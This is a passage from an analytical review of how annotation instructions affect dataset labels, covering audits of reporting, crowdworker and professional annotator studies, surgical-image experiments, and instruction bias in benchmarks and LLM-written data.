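The model's errors would not easily produce such a rise. Suppose the model correctly classifies a share *s* of the tasks with available instructions, and wrongly classifies a share *f* of the others as having them. If the true share with instructions is *p*, the reported share is *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which changes by (*s* − *f*) times any change in *p*. Since *s* − *f* cannot exceed 1, constant error rates would make the true rise look smaller. The model could have exaggerated the rise only if its error rates changed over time, for example because recent papers have longer appendices that it mistakes for instructions.

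Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that their search terms may favour papers by researchers who take annotation seriously enough to mention it in a title or abstract, so the rates could be too high for the field as a whole. They compared their sample with papers drawn at random from the same venues. Where the two differed significantly, the average gap was about 5 percentage points, and neither sample was consistently higher.

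### Hate speech datasets

Researchers who build hate speech datasets have good reason to write careful instructions, because they know that people disagree about what counts as hate speech. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, examined 135 datasets in 36 languages, mostly from a catalogue that researchers maintain. Quality assurance was missing or unclear for 69 of them. The creators of 13 reported training annotators at the start. The creators of 24 held meetings to discuss the labels, but the creators of only 10 explicitly said that they had refined the instructions as a result.

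Twenty-three datasets (17%) came with no definition of hate speech, and another 71 used a definition from earlier work. Reusing a definition makes datasets easier to compare, but it leaves open how annotators should label cases the original team never encountered.

These counts need careful interpretation because Wang and colleagues' sample includes several very large collections whose labels are a platform's own moderation decisions, for which the researchers wrote no instructions. Some teams may also have given annotators a definition and left it out of the paper.

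### "Not done" and "not reported"

This last problem affects all the audits, but not equally. Klie and colleagues cannot tell whether teams skipped pilots or thought them too ordinary to mention, and they assume that many more teams trained annotators and gave them feedback than reported doing so. The figures of 22% for pilots and 18% for training are therefore more like minimums than estimates.

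If 34% of tasks have instructions that a reader can get from the paper or its links, nobody outside the team can easily check which rules the annotators followed for the other 66%. Some of those teams may have posted their instructions elsewhere or be willing to send them on request, but readers would have to know to look or ask. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could not fully reproduce many human evaluations because the papers lacked essential information about annotators, materials and instructions.

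An unpublished document may still be a good one. To find out whether instructions are any good, someone has to read them.

### What workers thought of live tasks

Wu and Quinn studied task instructions on MTurk, expecting them to be bad. They collected tasks from about 1,300 requesters, picked 135 of those requesters at random and took one task from each, so that the few who post most of the work would not dominate the sample. Three workers rated a screenshot of each task on a scale from 1 to 5.

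The instructions received an average rating of 4.10. Vocabulary averaged 4.25, the order of the instructions 4.07, and the description of the requested data 3.99. Only 10 of the 135 tasks averaged below 3. Workers' confidence that they could give correct answers was lower, averaging 3.60.

An expert also checked each task against the seven rules that Wu and Quinn had collected from guides. For six of the rules, most requesters followed the rule when it applied. For example, 81% clearly explained their criteria and what each input meant. The exception was the rule to say what would lead them to reject work, which 77% did not follow.

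Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, found a similar result in a larger sample of 7,100 MTurk tasks of six types, posted between October 2013 and September 2014. Five workers from another platform, CrowdFlower, judged whether each task's goal and steps were clear, then gave it an overall rating. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5, with a standard deviation of 0.53. If the tasks' ratings were normally distributed, about 7% would fall below 3, close to the share in Wu and Quinn's sample (10 out of 135).

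The same researchers surveyed 100 CrowdFlower workers about their experience, and the answers were much less favourable. About half said that more than 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, and 14% said that more than 60% were. Around 27% completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across. A requester may therefore receive a full set of labels without knowing that the annotators were guessing.

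One likely reason for the difference is that the raters only read the tasks, while the survey asked people about tasks they had done. A missing rule does not make instructions harder to read, so it would hardly affect the ratings for vocabulary or order. Wu and Quinn similarly note that their workers rated static screenshots and may not have met the problems that cause frustration in practice. They also suggest that confusing tasks may be rare but memorable, which would make the survey answers too pessimistic.

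The expert checked all 135 tasks in five hours, or a little over two minutes each. That is long enough to see whether a task includes an example, but probably not to judge whether the example covers a difficult case.

### Survivorship bias

Wu and Quinn offer survivorship bias as another explanation for the high ratings. Suppose half of new requesters write unclear instructions, get useless answers and give up. A sample of tasks taken from the site a year later will mostly come from the other half, so requesters will appear to write well.

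Of the 135 requesters in the sample, 128 had posted tasks before, so few were beginners. This doesn't show that beginners write worse instructions, and Wu and Quinn say that theory needs more evidence. Gadiraju and colleagues provide a little evidence, a weak correlation between how many tasks requesters posted and how clear those tasks were. But posting more tasks had no significant effect on how much a requester's clarity changed. This fits better with unclear requesters leaving than with requesters learning to write clearer tasks, though the correlation is too weak to settle which explanation is right.

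Survivorship bias would make the ratings a poor guide to the instructions a newcomer would write. It is less of a problem for judging the instructions behind existing labels, since requesters who gave up early contributed fewer of those labels.

The mix of tasks is a bigger obstacle to applying the ratings to AI datasets. MTurk also carried surveys and simple jobs, such as looking up information, which need few rules. Wu and Quinn suspect that researchers' tasks are more demanding than the typical task on the site. Instructions for labelling toxicity could be much worse than the rating of 4.10 for a cross-section of MTurk suggests.

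### What professional annotators say

Many AI developers buy labels from companies that employ annotators, and neither MTurk ratings nor academic papers cover this work well. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 363 professional annotators at five such companies and kept 298 responses after removing unreliable ones. Most wanted requesters to put more time and resources into instructions. They named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their work, ahead of difficulty concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%).

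Annotators have an obvious reason to blame the instructions rather than themselves, although half of them also admitted to problems with concentration. They expected longer written descriptions to help, but in an experiment by the same researchers, longer text alone did not improve the labels. Still, they label images for a living and see many requesters' instructions, and their complaints make it hard to believe that most instructions are fine.

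### Do reporting checklists help?

Conferences and scientific societies have tried to improve reporting by giving researchers forms to fill in. In 2022 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs most of the conferences in the newer audit, introduced a Responsible NLP Checklist that asks authors to reflect on their data, annotation and ethics.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards. They scored each annotation task by the share of applicable details its researchers had reported, so agreement, for example, didn't count when there was only one annotator. They then fitted a trend line to the scores, allowing its level and slope to change in 2022.

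The scores had been rising steadily since 2018. They stepped up modestly in 2022, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and the scores then rose more slowly than before. The researchers considered whether the slowdown came from more studies using people to judge models' output, a task that tends to be poorly documented. But scores levelled off at about the same time for tasks that created datasets, so the changing mix of tasks cannot fully explain the slowdown.

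The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. It drew on a 2021 checklist from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which could have influenced researchers before 2022. The 2022 checklist may also have brought the weaker venues up to standard, since the gap between the ACL, EMNLP and NAACL conferences narrowed. With only four years of data before the change, it is hard to say how long the earlier rise would have continued without a checklist. The test used the overall score, so it does not show whether publication of instructions specifically jumped in 2022.

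Medical imaging offers a more direct test of whether dataset makers publish their instructions. The field's largest society, MICCAI (Medical Image Computing and Computer Assisted Intervention), hosts competitions in which teams' algorithms analyse the same labelled scans or surgical images. Before a competition, the organisers must post a report online. Under the society's guideline, this report should include the labelling instructions or a link to them. Rädsch and colleagues checked all the competitions registered over two years and found that 76% reported no labelling instructions.

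Rädsch and colleagues argue that competitions probably represent the best of current practice, since they attract a lot of attention and MICCAI's competitions make up about half of those in biomedical image analysis each year. There is no comparable figure from before the guideline, so the form may have helped somewhat, but organisers could evidently run a competition without answering that part of the form.

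Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) present the most detailed checklist for crowdsourcing in *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, but the checklist does not cover ordinary labelling. They developed it from existing guidelines, an analysis of 171 papers and interviews with ten experts. The details they consider relevant include the exact instructions, the annotation screen and its source code, pilots, training, the criteria for rejecting work, and how requesters chose and used gold items. One expert said that a paper raises a red flag if it compares interfaces without showing them, and a yellow flag if it omits the source code.

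Ramírez and colleagues limited their checklist to experiments, in which researchers compare conditions. They excluded data labelling because researchers often don't frame it as an experiment, but they believe experiments probably raise all the reporting problems of ordinary tasks and others. A dataset maker could therefore use most of the checklist and skip the parts about assigning workers to conditions.

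Klie and colleagues reviewed several templates for documenting datasets, including datasheets for datasets and data statements, and found that they concentrate on topics such as bias, annotators' backgrounds and intended use. The researchers found no checklist for quality management as a whole and recommended that conferences adopt one. Kunilovskaya and colleagues have since proposed a minimum set of details to report for every annotation task, including access to the instructions. They want similar standards when a language model does the labelling, covering the exact model and version, the prompts and the decision rules.

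Klie and colleagues also suggest having authors answer a structured survey about quality management, possibly as part of peer review. Teams could then state whether they ran a pilot and what they changed in the instructions afterwards, whereas an audit is limited to what the finished papers report.

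## Do better instructions produce better labels?

The best evidence comes from two experiments, one on a small MTurk task and one on images of surgery. In both, researchers gave different annotators different instructions for the same work, so they could attribute differences in the labels to the instructions. Comparisons of existing datasets can't isolate this effect, because a requester who writes careful instructions probably also chooses better annotators and checks their work more. The experiments support only some of the usual advice. Examples and pictures seem to help when they address a mistake annotators are making, but longer text on its own did not measurably improve the labels.

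### One MTurk task written eight ways

Wu and Quinn tested whether the seven rules they had collected from requesters' guides affect results. In their single task, workers took information from a picture and entered it in a required form, including a shortened web address. The task had known correct answers, which workers could get only by reading the instructions carefully, and all seven rules applied to it.

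Wu and Quinn then wrote eight versions of the instructions. The control version broke all seven rules, and each of the other versions followed one rule and broke the other six. A graduate student from outside the lab confirmed that the versions followed and broke the rules as planned. Fifteen workers used each version, 120 in total, and nobody could do the task twice.

The table gives the results in percentage points. Uptake, the share of workers who accepted the task after looking at it, was highest for the control. Wu and Quinn published the accuracy differences without saying which were gains and which were losses.

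| Rule that the version followed | Fall in uptake from the control | Difference in accuracy from the control |
|---|---|---|
| Use bullets | 20 | 3 |
| Define criteria and inputs | 26 | 10 |
| State the format | 21 | 10 |
| Name the tools | 18 | 30 |
| Give examples | 11 | 20 |
| Explain the grounds for rejection | 45 | 3 |
| Make every question answerable | 20 | 20 |
| *Smallest statistically significant difference* | *28* | *32* |

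No single rule changed accuracy significantly compared with the control. Wu and Quinn then compared all the versions with each other, which raised the threshold for significance to 37 points, and reported three significant gaps. The version that made every question answerable was 50 points less accurate than the version that named the tools and 40 points less accurate than the version with examples. They also reported a 40-point gap between the version that named the tools and the one that explained the grounds for rejection, but those versions were 30 and 3 points from the control, so they could be at most 33 points apart, which is not significant.

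The two remaining gaps are also less impressive than they look. They imply that the version with answerable questions scored 20 points below the control, which broke every rule. There is no obvious reason why making questions answerable would lower the score, so chance may have lowered it and widened both gaps.

Wu and Quinn's explanation for the gaps is plausible, though. Many workers forgot to shorten the web address. Naming a tool and giving an example both addressed that mistake, but putting the steps in bullets did not. By the same reasoning, if annotators disagree about insults to someone's edits, one labelled example of such an insult would help more than a tidier layout.

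Fifteen workers per version is too few to say much more. Suppose half the workers get the task right under each of two versions. The standard error of the difference between the two groups is then

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 15 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 15) ≈ 0.18

A difference usually has to be about twice its standard error to count as significant, so even a single comparison would need a gap of about 36 points. Wu and Quinn's published thresholds imply a somewhat smaller standard error, about 0.12, perhaps because workers could get half of the answer right. Even with that smaller error, the experiment would have detected a true 20-point gain in accuracy from a rule only about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 70% in a simple comparison of two versions, researchers would need about 90 workers per version, and for a rise from 50% to 60%, nearly 400.

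The experiment therefore doesn't show that bullets or clear definitions are useless. It also can't show what happens when instructions follow several rules at once, as most good instructions do. Wu and Quinn found no significant differences in how long workers took or how much they enjoyed the task, but suspected the experiment was too small to detect any.

The clearest result was that explaining the grounds for rejection cut the share of workers who accepted the task by 45 percentage points. Wu and Quinn attribute this to length, since that version had 199 words and the others averaged about 91. But it was also the only version that told workers in detail how they might lose their pay, which could deter people at any length. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. Either way, requesters who explain the grounds for rejection may wait longer for results, although doing so protects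 workers from unfair rejections.

### Text and pictures in surgical images

Rädsch and colleagues ran a much larger experiment after their survey of professional annotators. The annotators' complaints about instructions were partly second-hand, because the survey asked which problems their colleagues had. The annotators agreed that unclear instructions cause delays and rework. They expected both longer text and pictures to help, and the experiment tested both expectations.

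The task was to outline every surgical instrument in frames from videos of keyhole bowel surgery. The researchers already had high-quality reference outlines for the frames. They wrote three sets of instructions, all with the same slide design:

| Instructions | Slides | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal text | 7 | 168 | Short definitions, examples and the most common cases |
| Extended text | 10 | 446 | Adds counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as text printed over the video |
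| Extended text with pictures | 16 | 961 | Adds marked-up images of the cases, including rare ones |

All three sets of instructions define an instrument as a long, rigid object that someone inserts into the patient and handles from outside. The extended text adds that soft tubes, bandages and metal clips don't count. The third set also shows what these things look like.

Rädsch and colleagues had 234 frames labelled by five suppliers: MTurk and four companies that employ annotators. Each supplier labelled every frame four times with each of the three sets of instructions, producing 60 labelled copies of each frame and 14,040 in total. The 864 annotators (708 MTurk workers and 156 company employees) each saw only one set of instructions.

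The researchers scored each outline with the Dice similarity coefficient, which measures how far two areas overlap:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Here A is the set of pixels inside the annotator's outline, B is the set inside the reference outline, and A ∩ B is the set they share. If the instrument covers 1,000 pixels and the annotator marks 900, of which 855 are correct, the score is 2 × 855 / 1,900 = 0.90. Identical outlines score 1. A score of 0, which Rädsch and colleagues called a severe error, means that the outlines share no pixels, for example because the annotator missed the instrument or outlined something else.

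Median Dice scores can hide severe errors. If a fifth of outlines score 0 and the rest score around 0.95, the median stays close to 0.95. The researchers therefore used a two-part statistical model, with one part for the chance of a severe error and the other for the quality of outlines without one.

**Extended text made no measurable difference compared with minimal text.** The change in severe errors ranged from 32% fewer to 15% more, depending on the supplier, with a median close to zero. Median Dice scores did not change. The extended text had a fair chance to help, because the researchers had picked 101 of the 234 frames for a particular difficulty. Fifteen of those had text printed over the video, a case that the extended text explained how to handle and the minimal text didn't mention.

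**Adding pictures to the extended text cut severe errors at all five suppliers**, by 14% to 52%. In the model, the odds of a severe error with pictures were 0.37 times the odds with minimal text (95% credible interval 0.28 to 0.50). An annotator with a 20% chance of a severe error on an image with minimal text would have about an 8.5% chance with pictures.

Pictures helped annotators recognise instruments, mostly in difficult images with poor light or crossing instruments. A photograph of a transparent tube is probably more useful for spotting one than a sentence saying that instruments may be transparent. Once annotators had found an instrument, their outlines were no more accurate, as measured by Dice score, with pictures than with minimal text.

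The pictures may not explain the whole gain, because the third set also had more than twice as many words as the extended text and covered more rare cases. Length is an unlikely explanation, since some of the extra words only repeat definitions on successive slides and the earlier jump from 168 to 446 words had brought no gain. The added cases could have contributed. A fourth set with minimal text and pictures would have helped to settle this and also tested the shortest kind of illustrated instructions.

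The choice of annotator mattered at least as much as the instructions. With minimal text, the median Dice score was 0.93 at the median company and 0.67 on MTurk. Under the same conditions, a professional's odds of a severe error were 0.09 times those of an MTurk worker. Adding pictures reduced severe errors by 34% at the median company and 14% on MTurk. But MTurk's median Dice score rose by 20%, because it had much more room to improve.

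The comparison between professionals and crowdworkers is not entirely fair. MTurk workers used different software and labelled four images each, while each professional labelled 72 and so had more practice. The researchers also later classed about 20% of the images from MTurk as spam, meaning deliberately poor work submitted for the payment, which better instructions can't do much to prevent.

### Better instructions or more checking?

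A requester with extra money could spend it on better instructions or on checking the labels afterwards. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Quality Assured*. At the four annotation companies, an experienced worker reviews and corrects every outline before delivery. Requesters normally see only the corrected version, but the researchers arranged for a software company that handled the projects to export the labels before and after the review.

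The study covers 57,648 outlined images, 924 annotators and 34 QA workers. With minimal text, checking did not substantially improve the median Dice score at any company. With the two longer sets of instructions, it made no difference at two companies and raised the median by less than 2% at the other two. The severe errors are more informative, since medians hide them. The table gives the rate of severe errors before and after checking:

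| Company | Minimal text | Extended text | Extended text with pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% → 17% | 20% → 20% | 10% → 10% |
| 2 | 22% → 28% | 19% → 13% | 14% → 11% |
| 3 | 21% → 19% | 25% → 17% | 16% → 12% |
| 4 | 18% → 17% | 12% → 12% | 9% → 9% |

Instructions with pictures lowered the average error rate from about 20% to 12% without any checking. When annotators had only minimal text instructions, checking their labels left the average at about 20% and raised the rate at Company 2. The QA workers had the same instructions as the annotators, so when the instructions were vague, they had to guess about the same cases.

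Rädsch and colleagues' table shows a little more benefit from checking than their description of it as marginal suggests. With the extended text, checkers at Companies 2 and 3 removed about a third of the severe errors, bringing the rates down to 13% and 17%, about as low as pictures alone achieved there (14% and 16%). Checking the same kind of work at the other two companies achieved nothing. A requester can't easily tell in advance whether checking will help at the company it has hired, and the amount of editing is a poor guide. Company 1's checkers changed about one image in three and Company 4's about one in ten, yet Company 4 delivered better labels with both longer sets of instructions.

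In a further round, the companies labelled all 4,050 frames in the dataset using the instructions with pictures. Checking was more likely to improve the labels on images in which instruments were dark, crossed each other or were partly hidden, so Rädsch and colleagues suggest that companies focus their checking on these images. They advise requesters to improve the instructions first, because this takes relatively few resources. They did not report what it cost to write the instructions with pictures, but their argument is plausible for large projects, since a requester pays for instructions once and for checking on every image.

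The 2024 study almost certainly reuses the labels from the earlier experiment, because it has the same three sets of instructions, the same number of frames in the comparison and the same 708 MTurk workers. It therefore doesn't independently confirm that pictures help. Its total is larger because it also counts the checked versions and the further round on 4,050 frames. The evidence on instructions still rests on one experiment with one dataset. Rädsch and colleagues say they avoided using more datasets because the companies might have noticed that the instructions were gradually improving and made a special effort.

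Every supplier received the instructions in the same order: minimal text, then extended text, then pictures, with at least ten days between them. This kept the detailed instructions from influencing the earlier rounds. But a company's managers could have learned about the task by the third round, even though the annotators were new. If that learning had a large effect, the labels should have been better in the second round than in the first, and on average they barely were. Labels from MTurk workers, who had no managers, also improved with pictures. The fixed order probably doesn't explain most of the gain, but a random order would have ruled out that explanation.

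To keep the comparison fair, the researchers refused to answer annotators' questions. The instructions therefore mattered more than they would in a project where annotators can ask about a strange case, so the results may not apply as well there. The lead researcher of the first experiment had worked for understand.ai, the company that paid for its annotations, although this gives no obvious reason to favour pictures over text.

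### What went with agreement in 27 million microtasks

Other evidence comes from ordinary tasks rather than experiments. *Understanding Workers, Developing Effective Tasks, and Enhancing Marketplace Dynamics* (Jain, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2017) analysed 27 million microtasks that about 70,000 workers did on an unnamed commercial marketplace between 2012 and 2016. The marketplace drew workers from 139 sources, and only about 1.5% of the workers came from MTurk, so the results extend beyond MTurk.

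The researchers had no gold labels and measured disagreement instead. For each item, they took every pair of workers who had answered the same question and calculated the share of pairs with different answers. This is simply raw agreement subtracted from 1. They grouped repeated postings of the same task together, so that the biggest requesters would not dominate, and then split the tasks into two groups on each feature. Four features had a statistically significant link with disagreement:

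| Feature of the task | Median disagreement | Median disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the page | 466 or fewer: 14.7% | More than 466: 10.8% |
| Items in the batch | Fewer than 56: 16.9% | 56 or more: 8.6% |
| Boxes for typed answers | None: 10.2% | One or more: 16.0% |
| Prominent examples | None: 12.8% | One or more: 10.1% |

Pictures had no significant link with disagreement, unlike in the surgical experiment. The two results are compatible because Jain and colleagues counted any image on the page, and many of those were probably items for workers to label, not illustrations of a rule.

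The results for words and examples seem to support detailed instructions, and Jain and colleagues interpret them that way. They also found that workers disagreed much less when pages were longer in tasks that required gathering information, but page length made no significant difference in simple rating tasks. This fits the idea that instructions matter more for harder work.

But the links could have other causes. A requester who writes an example may also run a pilot, screen workers and choose answerable questions, and any of these could reduce disagreement. The measure of length counts all the words in the page's code, including the questions and the material to be labelled. Only 76 tasks had a prominent example, compared with 2,221 that didn't.

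Jain and colleagues illustrate the value of examples with two tasks in which workers searched for websites. Disagreement was 16% in the task with a detailed example and 45% in the one without. But they describe two other web-search tasks, neither with an example, in which disagreement was 25% and 4%, so similar tasks can evidently differ widely for reasons other than the use of an example.

The analysis may also have hidden the effect of very bad instructions. Jain and colleagues dropped every task with disagreement above 50% to remove those with subjective written answers. This would also have removed any task so confusing that most pairs of workers gave different answers.

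The features explain only a little of the remaining variation. Jain and colleagues divided tasks into ten equal groups by disagreement and trained a simple model to predict the group from the four features in the table. The model predicted the correct group 20% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

Such correlations can also be negative. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) reports instruction length and annotator agreement for six datasets labelled by annotators from one professional company. The dataset with the longest instructions, about 27,500 characters, had the lowest agreement, with at least four annotators choosing the same label for only 45% of items. The dataset with the shortest instructions, about 3,900 characters, had the highest agreement, at 90%.

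This is more likely because hard tasks need longer instructions than because long instructions confuse people. Items in the dataset with the longest instructions averaged 2,700 characters, against 32 in the dataset with the shortest, so annotators had far more to read and interpret. The pattern also isn't consistent. Another dataset had the second-longest instructions, at about 9,200 characters, and 86% of its items reached the same level of agreement.

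### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Neither experiment seems to have been directly replicated yet. *A Multi-Annotator Study of Segmentation Noise and Uncertainty in Turbid Underwater Images* (2026) notes that systematic studies of how people annotate images are largely confined to medicine, and cites one large experiment on instructions as an example. Experiments across existing datasets would also be hard to run, because most dataset makers don't publish their instructions.

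Most of the recent evidence comes from teams that revised their instructions during a project and measured agreement before and after. Agreement can rise substantially. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), annotators looked for enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unstated. As the team refined the instructions, agreement (alpha) rose from 0.018, barely better than chance, to 0.454 in the third set of texts.

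It isn't clear how much of this rise came from the wording, because the annotators were also gaining practice. The biggest jump came when the team limited the task to controversial content, and a narrower task may be easier. The team also noticed more mistakes towards the end of each set and attributed them to tiredness or overload, which clearer instructions might not fix.

*Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025) offers a somewhat better comparison. Two annotators with English teaching experience labelled 456 examples in three batches, discussing their disagreements and updating the instructions between batches. Their labels included the type of error and which words to highlight. Agreement rose most on the highlights, after the team thoroughly rewrote that section of the instructions.

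Practice should have helped with every label, so the larger rise on the one with rewritten instructions suggests that the rewriting also helped. But there were only two annotators, and they had helped to change the instructions. They may also have had more room to improve on highlights than on the other labels. *LazyReview* (2025) reports a stricter test with annotators who had no part in writing the instructions, and their kappa rose from 0.32 to 0.48 over successive versions.

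Requesters can also change the task instead of the instructions. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) describes a study in which 555 crowdworkers classified 1,000 app store reviews. When the job had two consecutive steps, workers were right 63% of the time in one step and 72% in the other. When they chose from a longer list of options in a single step, they were right 55% of the time. This supports Sabou and colleagues' advice to break a problem into simple pieces.

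These numbers may overstate the gain from splitting. A mistake in the first step can carry over into the second, so the share of reviews labeled correctly in both steps could be lower than either figure. The study also did not test wording. The workers may have done better because they had fewer labels to remember, not because the explanations were clearer.

### Completeness and readability

Guides disagree about how long instructions should be. Harvey and colleagues list the balance between completeness and readability among the decisions that affect label quality. Each new rule that covers a missing case makes the document longer, and annotators may then skip or forget the rule they need.

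The experiments give little evidence that longer instructions reduce accuracy. Accuracy with Wu and Quinn's longest version was within 3 points of the control. In the surgical image experiment, 446-word instructions did about as well as 168-word ones, and instructions with 961 words and pictures did best. None of these documents is very long, so the results may not apply to instructions of 30 or 300 pages.

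Length may still discourage workers. Wu and Quinn found much lower uptake for their longest version, while Jain and colleagues found that workers did not take significantly longer to start tasks with longer pages. Both could be true because Jain and colleagues' marketplace had more workers than it needed, so a task could fill quickly even if many people looked at it and decided against it. In a market with fewer workers, the same reluctance would cause delays.

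The reading time per item also depends on how many items each person labels. At 240 words a minute, the 961-word instructions for the surgical images take about four minutes to read. That is a little over three seconds per image for a professional who labels 72 images, but a minute per image for an MTurk worker who labels four, and many platforms don't pay separately for that time. Detailed instructions therefore make more sense when a few annotators each label many items. This may be one reason Jain and colleagues found less disagreement in larger batches, although they suggest that such batches also attract more serious workers and give them practice.

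A requester who needs many short-term workers could keep the text brief and use the remaining space to address the mistakes that workers make. Wu and Quinn's version with an example and Rädsch and colleagues' pictures both fit that advice. Finding those mistakes requires a trial with workers.

It is harder to say whether the advice applies to tasks such as labelling toxicity. Each experiment used a task with correct answers, and annotators mostly went wrong by overlooking a formatting requirement or an instrument. Annotators usually have little trouble seeing a toxic comment but find it hard to judge. The closest equivalent to a picture would be a labelled example of a borderline comment. It might settle that case, but it could also draw annotators towards whatever the example shows.

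## Can instructions bias the labels of people who follow them?

Instructions can bias labels, most clearly when annotators write text, because they tend to copy the examples and even the vocabulary in their instructions. When annotators choose labels instead, the requester's choice of definition or question can shift the results even if nobody makes a mistake. Checks on accuracy and agreement are unlikely to catch either problem, since the annotators did what the requester asked.

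### Copying the examples

Many tests of language models consist of questions that crowdworkers wrote after reading a short description of the task and a few sample questions. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2023) argue in *Don't Blame the Annotator* that workers repeat patterns from the samples, so a few types of question dominate the test. They call this instruction bias.

One example is Quoref, a dataset that tests whether a model can work out who or what a phrase refers to. About 36% of the sample questions in its instructions had the form "What is the name...", as did 57% of the questions that workers wrote for the training set and 60% of those in the test set.

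Parmar and colleagues looked for such patterns in 14 benchmarks, most of them question-answering tests. For each one, they read the sample questions, listed recurring phrases of two or more words, merged similar phrases and kept the most common. They then searched the finished dataset for the same pattern. On average, the most common pattern appeared in 73% of the samples and about 60% of the finished questions. In five datasets, it was more common in the training questions than in the samples.

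These figures don't prove copying. Several of the patterns are broad, such as "what" followed by "is", "did" or a similar verb, and many English questions would start that way without prompting. A requester may also have wanted a certain kind of question. Parmar and colleagues reply that datasets with similar aims have different patterns, and that each dataset's patterns match its own instructions.

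Their small experiment is better evidence. They asked ten graduate students to write five questions for each of two tasks, using instructions with and without the sample questions:

| Pattern | Without samples | With samples | Published test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How long" (questions about the duration of events) | 38% | 68% | 88% |
| "What is the name" (Quoref) | 8% | 32% | 60% |

The percentages fit 50 questions per version, so the same ten students probably wrote both sets. Each student's questions will also tend to resemble each other, so the data are more limited than the number of questions suggests. Still, the samples appear to have had a large effect. Even without samples, over a third of the duration questions used "how long" (first column), so the patterns in the published datasets come only partly from the instructions.

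### What copying did to model scores

If most questions in a dataset follow one pattern, a model may learn the pattern instead of the intended skill. Parmar and colleagues tested this on seven of the datasets with T5 and BART, two models from around 2020 that are tiny by current standards. They trained the models only on questions with the pattern, then compared their scores on test questions with and without it.

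The smaller T5 model averaged an F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) of 55.9 on questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the others. The larger T5 model averaged 54.5 and 50.0. This suggests that larger models depend less on the pattern, but the averages are not comparable. The first pair includes DROP, a test of reasoning with numbers, on which the score fell from 75.7 to 31.8, and the second pair leaves it out. The table uses the six datasets on which both T5 models have scores:

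| Training questions | Model | Score on questions with the pattern | Score on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those with the pattern | Smaller T5 | 52.6 | 44.0 |
| Only those with the pattern | Larger T5 | 54.5 | 50.0 |
| All | Smaller T5 | 53.2 | 48.0 |
| All | Larger T5 | 54.8 | 53.4 |

The larger T5 model still did better, and training on all the questions, as developers normally would, shrank the gap to 1.4 points. For BART, though, the same training left a gap of about 5 points at both sizes.

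Parmar and colleagues conclude that instruction bias inflates scores, but the inflation looks modest when a model trains on all the questions. About 65% of the test questions had the pattern. If only a third did, the smaller T5 model's average would fall from about 51.4 to 49.7, and some of that drop may occur because questions without the pattern are harder. On the other hand, the inflation could be larger than this, because the same workers wrote the questions without the pattern after reading the same samples, so those questions probably cover less of the skill than real ones would. Parmar and colleagues could not measure this because they knew of no suitable collection of natural questions.

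Their main advice is to vary the examples, for instance by showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool of good questions. Adding more examples may not be enough, since the five datasets in which workers amplified the pattern had relatively many. Removing the examples would bring back the mistakes they help prevent.

### One word in the instructions for a dialogue dataset

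Words in the instructions can also carry over into the data. Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, studied CCPE-M, a set of conversations about films in which one person plays a digital assistant and another plays its user. Forms of "like" made up 20 of the 324 words in the assistants' instructions. The assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations. When they did, 58% of users replied with the verb "like".

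The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, to recognise which sentences express a preference for a film, genre or person. They then replaced the verb "like" wherever it occurred in the test sentences:

| Test data | F1 score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentences | 79.1 | |
| "love" | 78.8 | −0.3 |
| "was incredibly affected by" | 75.0 | −4.0 |
| "have as my all time favorite movie" | 74.4 | −4.7 |
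| "am out of this world passionate about" | 73.8 | −5.3 |
| 211 sentences from Reddit | 65.9 | −13.2 |

The 5.3-point drop was the largest among the four replacements, and the most natural synonym caused almost no drop. Some of the longer phrases also produce odd sentences, such as "I have as my all time favorite movie Terminator 2", which could confuse a model for other reasons.

The 13.2-point drop on Reddit comments has several possible causes, since the training data were transcripts of speech and the comments were written. To estimate how much "like" contributed, Hansen and Søgaard replaced about a fifth of its uses in the training data with phrases from a thesaurus. The retrained model scored 67.5 on Reddit, recovering 1.6 of the 13.2 points. A more thorough replacement might have recovered more, but the result gives little reason to blame the instructions for most of the drop.

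There is better evidence that people repeat words from the questions they read. Researchers had 120 crowdworkers imagine being asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and the workers were much more likely to answer with the verb they had just read.

Changing the order of items in the instructions had a weaker effect. Taskmaster-1, a dataset of conversations about booking cinema tickets, used two sets of instructions that listed the film, city and cinema in opposite orders. Users and assistants mentioned the film before the city in 75% of conversations under the first set and 57% under the second. But they mentioned the cinema before the film in only 12% of conversations when the instructions listed the cinema last, and 14% when it was listed first. Most people seem to have kept to the order that felt natural.

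### Language models copy examples too

Developers now often have language models write this kind of data. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three models the instructions crowdworkers had followed for SNLI, a well-known dataset. For each photo caption, the writer produces three sentences: one that must be true, one that might be and one that can't be. Without the caption, a classifier should do no better than guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

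Without the captions, a BERT classifier correctly labeled 72% of the sentences that people wrote and between 86% and 96% of those that models wrote. Some clues to the labels came from the instructions. In the Llama 2 data, the word "Someone" appeared 4,092 times, always in a sentence that might be true, and the instructions' example of such a sentence also contained it.

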